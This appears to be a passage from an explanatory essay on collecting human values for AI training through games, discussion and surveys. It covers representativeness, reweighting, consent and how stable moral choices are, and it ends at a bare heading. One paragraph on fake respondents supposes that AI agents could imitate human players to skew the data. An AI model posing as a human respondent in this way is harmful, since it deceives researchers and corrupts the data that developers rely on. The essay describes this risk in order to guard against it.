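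Two groups played separately on the same day, one for 2 hours and 6 minutes and the other for 1 hour and 24 minutes. Players kept diaries of their decisions, doubts and disagreements with the group, and they could ask ChatGPT for advice. Afterwards, they discussed how their choices compared with what they do in real life.

De Ninno and colleagues turned this material into profiles and tested them in three steps:

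1. A language model sorted each player's material into "narrative tables". For every scene, these list the player's decision, the influences from inside and outside the game, the conversation, and the researcher's observations. The researchers checked the tables against the originals.
2. ChatGPT wrote a moral profile of each player. It worked from the tables, a description of the game, and an overview of how anthropologists study people's experiences and stories.
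3. ChatGPT predicted the player's answers to ten new yes-or-no questions about privacy. The players had answered the same questions a few days after the game.

One profile describes a player who knew the risks of sharing personal data, shared it anyway under urgency and group pressure, and later criticised the decision. A log of the game would contain only the decision to share. The profile also includes the player's criticism, which is closer to a value judgement than the decision itself.

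### What the predictions show

The researchers compared three versions of the model:

| What the model had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The player's tables | 51% |
| The tables and a description of the game | 68% |
| The tables, the description, and the anthropological material and instructions | 81% |

With ten players and ten questions, each version had 100 predictions. Random guessing would get about 50 right, so the first version did no better than chance and the third did much better.

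But a coin flip is a weak baseline here, because the cautious answer to all ten questions is "no". For example, players were asked whether they would scan an unknown QR code on a flyer, or enter their card details on an unfamiliar website. If they answered no eight times out of ten, a program that always guessed no would score 80% without using any information about them. De Ninno and colleagues don't report how the answers were split, so it is unclear how much of the 81% accuracy depends on information about individual players.

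All three versions also had the player's tables, so the comparison doesn't show what the game data contributed. Giving the model somebody else's profile could test this. If it still got about 81% right, it would mostly be relying on general knowledge of how people behave online. The gap between the second and third versions is only 13 predictions, from ten people, so it might well disappear with different players.

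All three versions did fairly poorly at predicting the answers of a player with a background in law enforcement. The first version got four right, and the other two got six. This player sounded confident and often swayed the group, but left the decision to others when unsure, so the record contained little evidence of what the player would do alone.

The questions also asked what people would do, not what they should do. Someone who connects to free airport Wi-Fi may care about privacy but care more about checking their email. The game had also taught some players about risks, including those of public Wi-Fi, which partly shaped their later answers.

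De Ninno and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It shows that an hour or two of play gives a language model plenty to write about a person, but not yet that the resulting profile predicts better than a sensible guess about people in general. The researchers customised ChatGPT only with instructions and documents, and did not train a model on the profiles.

### How talk becomes data

Some of what people say is lost or changed at every step of turning a conversation into data. Notes contain only what the note-taker noticed and had time to write down. Audio recordings capture more, but someone has to transcribe them, work out who is speaking when people interrupt each other, and recognise jokes. Teams working in several countries may also have to translate.

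One TechEthos comment on climate engineering reads like an argument between two or three people, though Buchinger and colleagues print it as a single comment. It begins by calling the technology perhaps a good solution if everybody benefits. It then argues that poor countries would feel the improvement too, but objects that they have no vote, so the rich would decide everyone's future. If different people made these points, the record has merged people who disagreed into one person with mixed feelings.

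A coder then has to label it. "Equity" fits, but the label drops the condition that everyone should benefit and the objection about who decides. Another coder might have chosen "fair decision-making". To find out how much the labels depend on the coder, a team can have two people code the same comments separately. Suppose they each read 100 comments, each label 30 of them "equity", and agree on 80 of the 100. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, or 58 comments. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

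kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

So 80% agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

A written profile can keep the conditions and hesitations that a label drops, but the writer has more freedom to invent. De Ninno and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce plausible but inaccurate interpretations. They also told the model what kind of account to write, including that it should describe a changing "moral world" instead of fixed traits. Part of the profiles' style, and perhaps some of their content, therefore came from the instructions.

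In this study, language models sorted the evidence, wrote the profiles, made the predictions and helped write the questions, so a misreading at the first stage could carry through to the others. The researchers reduced this risk by reviewing the tables and editing the questions. Letting players read and correct their own profiles could reduce it further. The full protocol includes a round of feedback and refinement, but the researchers left it out of this first test.

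### Game masters, roles and dominant speakers

A game master can influence players through tone of voice, by hurrying them, or by making one character more sympathetic than another. In the privacy game, the game master also wrote the observations that went into the tables. De Ninno and colleagues recognise this as a possible source of bias. They used the same game master and scenes for both groups, which made the sessions more alike, but any bias would have affected both. To measure the effect, several game masters would have to run the same script with similar groups. De Ninno and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually take over parts of the job. That would make sessions more consistent, though a bias in the AI would reach every player.

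Players' roles also matter. An early version of the TechEthos game secretly assigned players to argue for or against a future, or to be undecided. The designers dropped this idea because playing a character could keep people from expressing their own views. A seat on a world council is also a role, but a useful one here because it directs players' attention to what would be best for everyone. Even when people play as themselves, their choices may not reflect their values. One player in the privacy game gave away an email address out of curiosity about what would happen next. The diary helped by letting players review and explain such decisions.

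In a group, confident speakers can also make their own views look like everyone's. One player in the privacy game tended to defer to the group, and the player who regretted sharing data had shared it partly because others insisted. Players could record disagreement in their diaries. TechEthos had people talk in pairs before speaking to the room, and moderators asked for a show of hands after each answer to see who else agreed. However, everyone can see raised hands and sticky dots, so people can copy their neighbours. The storytelling exercise also had a "Yes, and..." rule that required each speaker to build on what the previous one had said, which gives everyone a turn but makes it awkward to object. Private votes before and after each discussion would better separate players' own views from the group's influence.

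Group influence also means that 331 participants don't provide 331 independent opinions. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the number at each table, and ρ is the share of the variation in their views that comes from differences between tables. With 331 people at tables of five and an assumed ρ of 0.25, the effective number is 331/2, or about 166.

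### What talk adds and what it costs

Discussion allows people to reject the question. Players of the Moral Machine had no way to say that age shouldn't matter, but a TechEthos participant could object that technology alone might cool the climate without improving society. Discussion also lets people attach conditions to their answers. "Yes, if poor countries get a vote" is a more useful instruction than yes or no, both for a policymaker and for someone writing principles for an AI system. When a group has to agree on which card to discard, the discussion can reveal what people will give up and what they insist on keeping. But the decision is made by the group, so a researcher can't assume that every player supported the compromise.

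The main drawback is the amount of labour required. The 331 participants gave about 1,300 hours of their time, and moderators and coders had to work as well. The highest-numbered comment that Buchinger and colleagues quote is 652, which suggests only about two recorded comments per person. Language models can greatly reduce the work of coding comments, but people still have to meet and talk, as they do in citizens' assemblies.

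Sessions are also hard to compare. TechEthos used different decks for different technologies, and a card that one group discarded early might have dominated another group's discussion. In the privacy game, players who refused to help the concierge faced a different choice in a later scene. If one group talks more about fairness than another, the reason could be the players, the moderator or the path the group took through the game. A researcher could reduce this problem by giving every group a few identical scenes, but players' choices would then matter less.

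Discussion is therefore better suited to finding out which considerations matter than to measuring how much weight a population gives them. Liao and Muller proposed a similar use of stories. People first complete open-ended stories in their own words, and researchers analyse these for values. The researchers then write narrower scenarios and collect choices that an AI system could learn from. The proposal was at an early stage, with six individual volunteers and one short group workshop. But the same order makes sense for games, because the designers of a dilemma game could learn from a few dozen conversations which answers the game needs to offer.

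## Who plays, and how far statistics can correct the sample

To estimate how many people hold a given view, researchers need a sample that resembles the population, and a game's players usually don't. Researchers can recruit more carefully, reweight the answers afterwards, or do both. The best evidence on how well this works comes from polls, including one on a games console, because their errors could later be measured against an election result or an official count.

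### Four ways to find players

An open website accepts anyone who visits. The Moral Machine recruited this way, and its players were mostly male. A game studio can instead place questions inside a game that people already play. Paid online panels, like the crowdsourcing sites used for Democratic AI, supply participants within hours, but those participants have all signed up to do tasks for money. For an invited random sample, researchers pick addresses or phone numbers by chance and try to persuade the people they reach to take part.

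| Route | Reach | Main cost | Typical skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open website | Up to millions | Building and publicising the site | Young, educated men interested in technology |
| Inside a commercial game | Thousands to over a million | Winning a studio's cooperation | The audience of that game |
| Paid online panel | Hundreds to tens of thousands | A fee for each participant | People who answer questions for money |
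| Invited random sample | About a thousand to tens of thousands | Many calls or letters per answer | People willing to answer a stranger |

Random samples have become less random as more people refuse to take part. The response rate of American telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, according to figures cited by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. This weakens the case for paying for random samples, but it doesn't make the other three routes any better.

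### The survey inside SMITE

Griffiths and colleagues tried the second route in SMITE, an online combat game with more than ten million players. The studio put a QR code in the game's main menu that linked to a survey of about ten questions on climate policy, written with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The survey took under a minute to complete. The researchers also advertised it on Facebook and Instagram through paid adverts.

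| | Paid adverts | Inside SMITE |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the first page | 7,257 | 4,352 |
| Started | 398 | 2,539 |
| Finished | 179 | 2,148 |

About half of those who opened the survey from the game finished it, compared with 2.5% of those who saw the advert. This comparison overstates the game's advantage, since anyone who scans a code has already decided to look, while people see an advert without choosing to. Still, the in-game version took only days of technical work, not counting the time spent building the survey system and persuading the studio.

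About 84% of respondents were men and 9% were women. Most were between 18 and 35, and far more came from the United States than from any other country. Griffiths and colleagues had expected a smaller imbalance, because women make up nearly half of Europe's console and video game players. Game players overall may be fairly balanced even when the players of one game are not, so the researchers recommend using a wider variety of games.

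PlanetPlay, the platform that ran the survey, has since done this with UNDP in a poll called Play2Act. The poll reached 181,000 players in 189 countries through 24 games, according to Energy Live News' *Play on! Video games inspire greener habits* (2025). GamesMarket's *Study* reports that the studios involved have more than 80 million players a week, so the respondents amount to fewer than one in 400 of one week's players. A good mix of games can balance the numbers of men and women, but players still choose whether to answer.

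These were ordinary surveys that people reached through a game. A values game advertised in the same menu would probably draw much the same crowd.

### From 1.2 million players to 73,000 phone calls

UNDP's Peoples' Climate Vote was the largest use of games for polling, but it later stopped using them. In late 2020, UNDP and the University of Oxford bought thirty-second advert slots in mobile games such as Angry Birds to run a poll. Players said whether climate change was a global emergency and chose the policies they wanted from a list of 18. About 1.2 million people in 50 countries answered, in 17 languages, according to Cosmos' *The people have spoken*, and 64% called climate change an emergency.

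Oxford researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and education. UNDP's *World's largest survey of public opinion on climate change* (2021) reports a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That margin covers random sampling error, but not the possibility that people who answer a poll in Angry Birds think differently from people who close it or have never played the game.

Some people had no chance to answer the survey. Cassie Flynn, who co-wrote its report, told Living on Earth in *Angry Birds and the People's Climate Vote* (2021) that the team had seen "the digital divide in action", especially in the least developed countries and small island states. The survey did not include China or South Korea and had little data from sub-Saharan Africa.

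For the 2024 edition, the polling firm GeoPoll dialled mobile numbers at random and set quotas for age, gender and education. The University of Oxford's *80% of people worldwide want stronger climate action by governments* gives a sample of just over 73,000 people, about a sixteenth of the earlier one. But the 2024 edition covered 77 countries instead of 50, in 87 languages instead of 17, and those countries hold 87% of the world's population, up from 56%. Respondents needed a phone, but they didn't need an internet connection or have to read anything.

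This was a good tradeoff for anyone who wants to know what a country thinks, but it was laborious. UNDP's *How the Vote Works* reports a response rate of 6.8%, or roughly 15 people approached for each one who answered.

### Reweighting the players

Post-stratification, which Awad and colleagues applied to the Moral Machine's American players, takes the average answer in each cell, such as women under 35, and combines the cells according to their size in the population:

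estimate = (N<sub>1</sub> × y<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub> × y<sub>2</sub> + ...) / (N<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub> + ...)

where N is the number of people in a cell of the population and y is the average answer among the players in that cell.

Suppose 1,000 people play a game about a new policy, and the players are much younger than the public.

| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 80% | 20% |
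| Share of the public | 35% | 65% |
| In favour of the policy | 60% | 30% |
| Weight of each player | 0.44 | 3.25 |

The raw result is 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 30 = 54% in favour. Weighting each group's answers by its share of the public divided by its share of the players gives 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 30 = 40.5%, which is no longer a majority.

The correction has a price. The result now depends heavily on 200 older players, each of whom counts more than seven times as much as a younger one. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted players who would provide the same precision:

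effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.4375² + 200 × 3.25²), or about 441, so the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 4.6. That increase is worth accepting if the weights remove a 13.5-point error, which they do only if the older players answer as other older people would.

Using more cells makes this assumption easier to believe, since a 70-year-old woman with a degree probably resembles others like her more than she resembles everyone over 35. But as the number of cells grows, many soon have few or no players. Analysts handle this with multilevel regression and post-stratification, in which a statistical model estimates each cell's answer partly from its own players and partly from similar cells.

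As a simplified example, suppose three of the four players in a cell favour a policy that 50% of all players favour. Four players are too few to make the cell's 75% reliable. If the model counts the overall average as 16 extra players, eight of them in favour, the estimate becomes 11 out of 20, or 55%. If the cell had 300 in favour out of 400, the same 16 extra players would hardly matter, and the estimate would be 74%. A real multilevel model uses the data to estimate how strongly to pull estimates toward the average, and does so separately for age, sex, state and so on.

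### The Xbox election polls

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a very unrepresentative sample. During the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign, 345,858 people answered a poll on the Xbox games console about how they would vote, giving 750,148 interviews in total. Of these people, 93% were men, compared with 47% of the electorate, and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19% of the electorate.

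The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the votes cast for the two main candidates.

The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and choice in the 2008 election. This produced 176,256 cells, with about two respondents per cell, so they needed the multilevel model. After the correction, their estimate on the day before the election differed from the national result by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are not the main audience for games consoles, the Xbox estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

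This is the best evidence that statistics can correct a sample of players, but the correction depended on unusually good information. Respondents had given their party and their previous vote, which predict the next vote far better than age or sex. The researchers also knew how common each type of voter was from a 2008 exit poll of 101,638 people, so their cheap, unrepresentative poll relied on a large conventional one.

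Later work on the same campaign shows why the political questions mattered. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox results for party as well as demographics and found that much of the apparent movement in opinion came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans answered. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, reports that campaign events changed who responded more than how people meant to vote. The same error could affect a values game. After a fatal crash involving a driverless car, people with strong feelings about such cars might rush to play, and it would look as if the public had changed its mind.

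A values game has no past vote to weight by. The nearest substitute would be to ask players a few questions from a good random survey, on topics such as inequality or trust in technology, and weight the sample so that their answers match the survey's. This would help most if the answers predicted players' choices in the game as well as party predicts votes. There would be no election result to check the weighted estimates against.

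### Why more players do not help

A large survey can still be wrong if its respondents don't represent the population, though organisers of large surveys often treat size as a sign of quality. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll, mostly from car owners, telephone owners and its own subscribers. It predicted a heavy defeat for Franklin Roosevelt, who won every state but two.

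Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error in such cases:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here n is the number of people who answered and N is the size of the population. σ measures how much people's views vary, and is 0.5 when they split evenly on a yes-or-no question. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's view and whether they answered. The formula is exact and needs no assumptions about how people came to take part, as long as the recorded answers are true.

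Suppose a country of 100 million adults is evenly split on a policy. A million of them play a game about it, but supporters are slightly keener, so 1.05% of supporters play and 0.95% of opponents do. The game then shows 52.5% in favour, which is 2.5 points too high. In Meng's terms, ρ, the correlation between playing and supporting the policy, is only 0.005, and the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = 0.025. The usual margin of error for a million answers is 0.1 points, so the wrong result would look very precise.

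A random sample of about 400 people would typically be as accurate as this million. If publicity brought in ten times as many people in the same proportions, the result would stay at 52.5% and the margin of error would shrink to 0.03 points. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size in a large 2016 election survey, where Donald Trump's supporters were less likely to report their support. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 randomly chosen people.

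Survey estimates can rarely be checked against actual counts outside elections, but during the pandemic health authorities counted vaccinations. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the official figures for May 2021.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate of adults vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
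| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

In April, a week of Facebook answers was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Both large surveys had invited people at random, one from Facebook's active users and the other from households with a known phone number or email address, so random invitations don't guarantee accuracy either. The smallest survey recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. But small surveys aren't always more accurate, since two of the three other small to medium surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

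The Indian version of the Facebook survey did worse, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024). It collected 25,000 answers a week, but its estimates were typically only about as accurate as those from a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of 2,700 people was more accurate, but still only matched a random sample of about nine.

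Paid panels have the same problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) studied a 60,000-person American survey that drew people from an online panel and matched them to the adult population by traits such as gender and race. The survey still underestimated Trump's 2024 vote. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but each was only about as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 people. Correcting the estimates using the size of the bias in 2016 cut the typical error from 13 points to 5, because the bias was similar in both elections. Someone running a values game has no earlier result to estimate the bias from.

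### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting fails when players differ from non-players in the same cell. In the invented example, 30% of older players favour the policy. Suppose that 50% of older people in general favour it. True support would then be 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 50 = 53.5%, so the raw result of 54% is off by half a point and the weighted result of 40.5% is off by 13 points.

Something like this could easily happen with the SMITE data. Most respondents over 60 said the world should do nothing about climate change, while younger groups strongly favoured urgent action. In UNDP's 2021 vote, 58% of people over 60 called climate change an emergency. The questions differed, but the few older players of an online combat game are probably an unusual group, as Griffiths and colleagues suggest. Weighting by age would multiply their influence.

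The vaccine surveys test this more directly. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos data using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. This raised the Axios–Ipsos overestimate by one point, to two. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period, so most of the difference came from who took part. The Census survey was weighted by education and race as well, and was still more than ten points off in late May.

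People's reasons for playing a values game may be connected to the values it is meant to measure. A game about which technologies to allow will appeal to people who enjoy technology. A long game about sharing wealth needs players with free time, and a competitive game may put off people who dislike competition. Two women of 40 with the same education can differ in all of these ways, and census tables don't record these differences.

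Statistics can't correct this without some assumption about the people who didn't answer. Chooi cites work by Dominitz and Manski in which a reported error of about 3 points grew to about 49 once they allowed for uncertainty about how non-respondents lean. This shows how much of a poll's stated precision comes from assuming that the majority who didn't reply resemble the people who did. Taken strictly, the result would make nearly all polling useless, but the record of election polls doesn't support that conclusion.

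A sensible check would be to invite a small random sample, perhaps 1,000 people, to play the same game, pay them well and follow up with those who don't reply. If their choices matched the volunteers' reweighted choices, the larger dataset would deserve more trust. If not, the difference would give a rough measure of the volunteers' bias, which the analyst could use to correct the volunteers' results. The volunteers would still be useful for testing many versions of a dilemma.

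Self-selection also distorts the answers to some questions less than others. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook surveys estimated changes over time, and the gap between men and women in the United States, better than overall vaccination rates. A bias cancels out when it affects both sides of a comparison equally, but it isn't always equal. Bradley and colleagues found that both large American surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

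### Repeat players, bots and AI agents

All these calculations assume that each record comes from a different person. The Xbox poll could limit people to one answer a day, and more than 30,000 people answered at least five times. An analyst who can tell which answers came from the same person can track changes of mind and still count each person once.

The SMITE survey used no accounts or cookies. Anyone who returned saw a message that they had already taken part. This check depended on the browser, and Griffiths and colleagues note that a technically aware player could get round it. They also stored a scrambled version of each internet address to flag possible repeats, but this can mistake two people in one household for one person answering twice. They accepted weak checks because identity controls would have slowed people down and led to fewer answers.

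That is reasonable for a trial survey that changes nothing. But if the answers were going to shape a widely used AI system, people would have a motive to cheat. If 10,000 honest players were evenly split, 500 fake players on one side would move the result to 52.4%, well outside the usual margin of error.

Weighting can make cheating easier. If an analyst weighted the SMITE respondents so that men and women counted equally, a fake player who ticked "female" would have about 9.5 times the influence of one who ticked "male". Anyone who knew the weighting scheme could work out which kind of person to impersonate.

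The SMITE system recorded how long people spent on each question, which would expose a crude script. But an AI agent can pause for as long as a person would, vary its choices and give plausible reasons for them. A developer who used its answers would be training one model on the values of another while believing they came from the public. Requiring a verified account would make mass fakery harder, but it would also drive away people who don't want to be identified, and their views about technology and government may well differ from those of the remaining players.

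### Children and consent

Games reach many children. About 550,000 of the 1.2 million people in the 2021 climate vote were under 18, according to UNDP's *What surveying 50 countries taught us about climate action*. In a related poll of G20 countries, more than 302,000 of the 689,000 participants were under 18, according to UNDP's *Reports & Resources*. UNDP presented this as an achievement because elections exclude them. The 2024 telephone survey interviewed people aged 15 and over.

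Children will live with AI systems for longer than anyone else, which is a good reason to hear from them, but it doesn't settle whether an AI system should follow a ten-year-old's moral judgements. An analyst who weights the sample has to decide, because they must choose what share of it under-18s should make up. Setting that share to zero would discard nearly half of the 2021 answers.

Children also make consent harder. A thirty-second slot in a mobile game is long enough to ask about climate policy, but too short to explain AI training to a child or get a parent's permission. Adults may not understand what they are agreeing to either. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the games industry already collects large amounts of personal data, often without players knowing what data it collects or why. They offer their survey as an alternative in which players choose what to provide.

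They also published the full SMITE dataset for other people to analyse. That is good scientific practice, but it means somebody could train an AI system on the answers, although the players only agreed to give their views on climate policy. Because the survey was anonymous, a player who objected later could not identify their record and withdraw it. A fair request for consent in a values game would at least name the developer, describe the kind of system the choices will train, and state whether players can withdraw consent later.

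Asking players for consent creates a further sampling problem. Suppose half the players trust AI companies and half don't, and 80% of the first group agree to let their choices be used for training, but only 40% of the second. Two-thirds of the training data would then come from people who trust AI companies. Weighting by age and sex wouldn't fix this. Researchers could ask players about trust before asking for consent and weight by the answers, provided that players who refuse still allow the researchers to count them.

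### Languages and countries left out

People who can't read or access the game have no weight in the results. Play2Act offered ten languages, according to UNDP, which is enough to reach players in 189 countries but not everyone in them. People who answer in a second language are likely to be better educated than their neighbours.

The choice of platform also affects who is sampled. Yang and colleagues estimate that 87% of American adults were active Facebook users in 2021, compared with 40% of Indian adults, and that 76% of the Indian users were men. The survey's weights were supposed to correct for this, but the weighted Indian sample was still 66% male, although men make up 52% of Indian adults. This is probably because the weights relied on the gender in people's Facebook profiles. Many Indians share phones and accounts, and some deliberately give a different gender online. A values game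 that took its players' details from their accounts would have the same errors, and they would be largest in the countries where it had the fewest players.

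## Whether choices in a game reflect what players value

Even a game with representative players could mislead a developer, because their choices may have little to do with their values. Players might choose differently in a game than in real life, or give a different answer next week. The scoring or time limit might push them towards one option. They might pick something to see what happens and regret it later. Researchers have tested fairly well how choices relate to real behaviour and how stable they are, but have much less evidence on whether players stand by them.

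### From imagined choices to real ones

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, ran a version of the trolley problem with live mice. In a laboratory, 192 students each saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same scene and said what they would do.

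Among the students who only read about the mice, 34% would not have pressed the button, while 16% of those facing real cages didn't press it. The first group had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas a week or two before the laboratory session. Their ratings didn't predict who would press the button, but they did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable it made them.

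The experiment has some weak points. On average, the students were 55% certain that no shock would follow, although most still felt very uncomfortable. The ratings also concerned what was morally appropriate, while the laboratory results showed what students did, and people sometimes do things they think are wrong.

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later study by Bostyn and other colleagues, each of 794 participants could let two people receive a real, painful but safe shock or redirect it to a third person. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain, and their first choices did not help predict their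 second. Both results would follow if four in five people redirected the shock each time, whatever they did before, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% would then switch.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' money. Each of 301 people decided in 15 scenarios whether to pull a lever, which would destroy the $1 bonuses on one track and save those on the other. One scenario, picked at random, was carried out with real bonuses, and the person deciding kept their own bonus either way. All of them had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier, and those who had consistently minimised deaths were more likely to minimise lost bonuses. The evidence was weaker for people who pulled the lever when it didn't reduce the loss, and the study is also limited by its small $1 stakes.

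Real choices can be more or less harmful than hypothetical ones, so a developer can't apply one standard correction. With the mice, real choices moved towards less total harm. But *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that real choices could dramatically contradict hypothetical ones, with people more willing to harm others for money when the choice was real. The study also found that giving people more detail about a hypothetical situation brought their answers closer to what people really did. Games can show that detail, which is a good argument for using them.

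### Dilemmas in virtual reality

*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) is a study of the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a trolley is to push a large man into its path. Twenty people faced the dilemma in a virtual-reality headset, and 70% pushed him. Of another 20 people who read the dilemma instead, 20% called pushing him morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it.

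*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on such experiments. Five of its comparisons are below. In the switch dilemma, the player diverts the trolley with a lever, without touching anyone.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sacrificed one person in virtual reality | Chose this in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, first study) | 40 | 70% | 20% |
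| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, second study) | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |
| Switch | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Switch | 60 | 82% | 77% |

All five differences are in the same direction as the mouse experiment's result. But nobody was in danger in either version, so these studies show that presentation matters but don't establish that choices made in a headset are closer to real ones. Urgency may explain part of the difference in the experiment by Francis and colleagues, where a voice told players that if they were going to push the man they should do it now, and the people on the track shouted for help. In two other studies in the review, with 85 and 93 participants, people's responses to driving dilemmas differed little between a headset and a flat screen, or between a realistic scene and a text description.

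### How players treat game characters

Many players treat the characters in commercial games much as they treat people. Weaver and Lewis (2012) had 75 people fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much concerns such as care, fairness and purity matter to their moral judgements. The participants then played the first act of *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. Most made moral choices and treated the characters as if they were dealing with real people. According to *It’s Double Edged*, a summary of research on morality and video games, their decisions in the game resembled their questionnaire answers.

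A study of players recruited from an online forum about *Mass Effect*, a series of space adventure games, had weaker results. Players' scores for care, fairness and purity all correlated with their decisions, but only care predicted them. *Design Bioethics*, which argues for using games in ethics research, cites several studies in which most players said they chose as they would in real life. It also points out that players like characters who are better-looking than themselves but share their moral outlook.

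This evidence is encouraging, but it rests largely on what players say about themselves. Someone who says "I would do the same in real life" is making the sort of prediction that was often wrong in the experiments with shocks. Real behaviour isn't the right standard either, since people don't always live up to their values. If players' choices in a game match their considered moral views, the game may be measuring what a developer wants, even if it fails to predict what players would do under pressure.

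### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients were repeated, with their left and right positions swapped and their details reordered so that people were less likely to recognise them. Where the answer was clear, people changed it about 1% of the time or less. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the two studies were perfectly consistent.

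These rates are higher than they seem, because nobody can depart from their usual answer more than half the time. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer to the controversial pairs about 86% of the time. Someone that consistent who answered the same pair twice would give different answers 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Rushing doesn't seem to explain why people sometimes departed from their usual choice, since they took longer over those answers. They were least consistent when their other answers suggested that they had almost no preference between the two patients, as the choice model predicts.

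Repetition can also show whether an even split comes from people who disagree or from people who can't decide. For one pair of patients, the answers split 53 to 47. If everyone had answered at random, each person would have given their more common answer about 59% of the time over 20 showings. They actually gave it 86% of the time, so the split came mostly from disagreement between people.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also trained small AI models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least stable answers than for the group with the most stable. About 1,000 others had started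 the study but dropped out or failed attention checks. Answers could easily be less stable in a public game, where nobody pays players to concentrate.

Changes in people's answers are hard to interpret. Some participants relied on fewer details about the patients as the sessions went on. A developer should prefer their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier answers if they were getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from records of choices alone, and need people's reasons as well.

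A designer might try to save time by choosing each dilemma based on the player's earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested such methods on simulated people. The methods coped with small amounts of noise, but when the simulated people changed their views drastically and each patient in a dilemma had many features, the methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. Some of these methods deliberately choose close calls, which real people answer least consistently.

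### Clocks, crowds and points

Designers can bias answers without meaning to, as the Moral Machine's designers did by leaving out an option for equal treatment. Time limits can distort answers just as much. In one study in Pucci and Gagliardi's review, drivers in a simulator had two seconds to react in poor visibility. More than a third failed to choose the empty side even when there were five pedestrians on the other, but this doesn't show that they were indifferent to killing five people. With less extreme limits, time pressure made people's choices less consistent in one study and less utilitarian in another. In a third, it made drivers more willing to sacrifice themselves.

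Seeing other players' choices can also influence what a player chooses. In studies on self-driving cars in the same review, participants minimised total harm more often when they saw others doing so. A message such as "82% of players agree with you" could therefore make opinion look more united than it is. The Moral Machine and the rescue-drone game by Deshmukh and colleagues give players feedback only at the end, so it cannot influence their first round, but someone who plays again may be aiming for a particular result.

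Points change what an option is worth to the player. Suppose that, without points, 70% of players send the rescue drone to the crowded building, which gives a gap in worth of 0.85. The designer then adds a bonus for speed, and the less crowded building is nearer. If the bonus is also worth 0.85 to players, the split becomes 50 to 50. A researcher who ignored the bonus would conclude that players don't care how many people they save.

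In commercial games, players' choices may also reflect the game's rewards. *Mass Effect* rewards players for building a reputation as either considerate or ruthless, so a player may make a later choice to protect the reputation they have already built.

### Steering Arena

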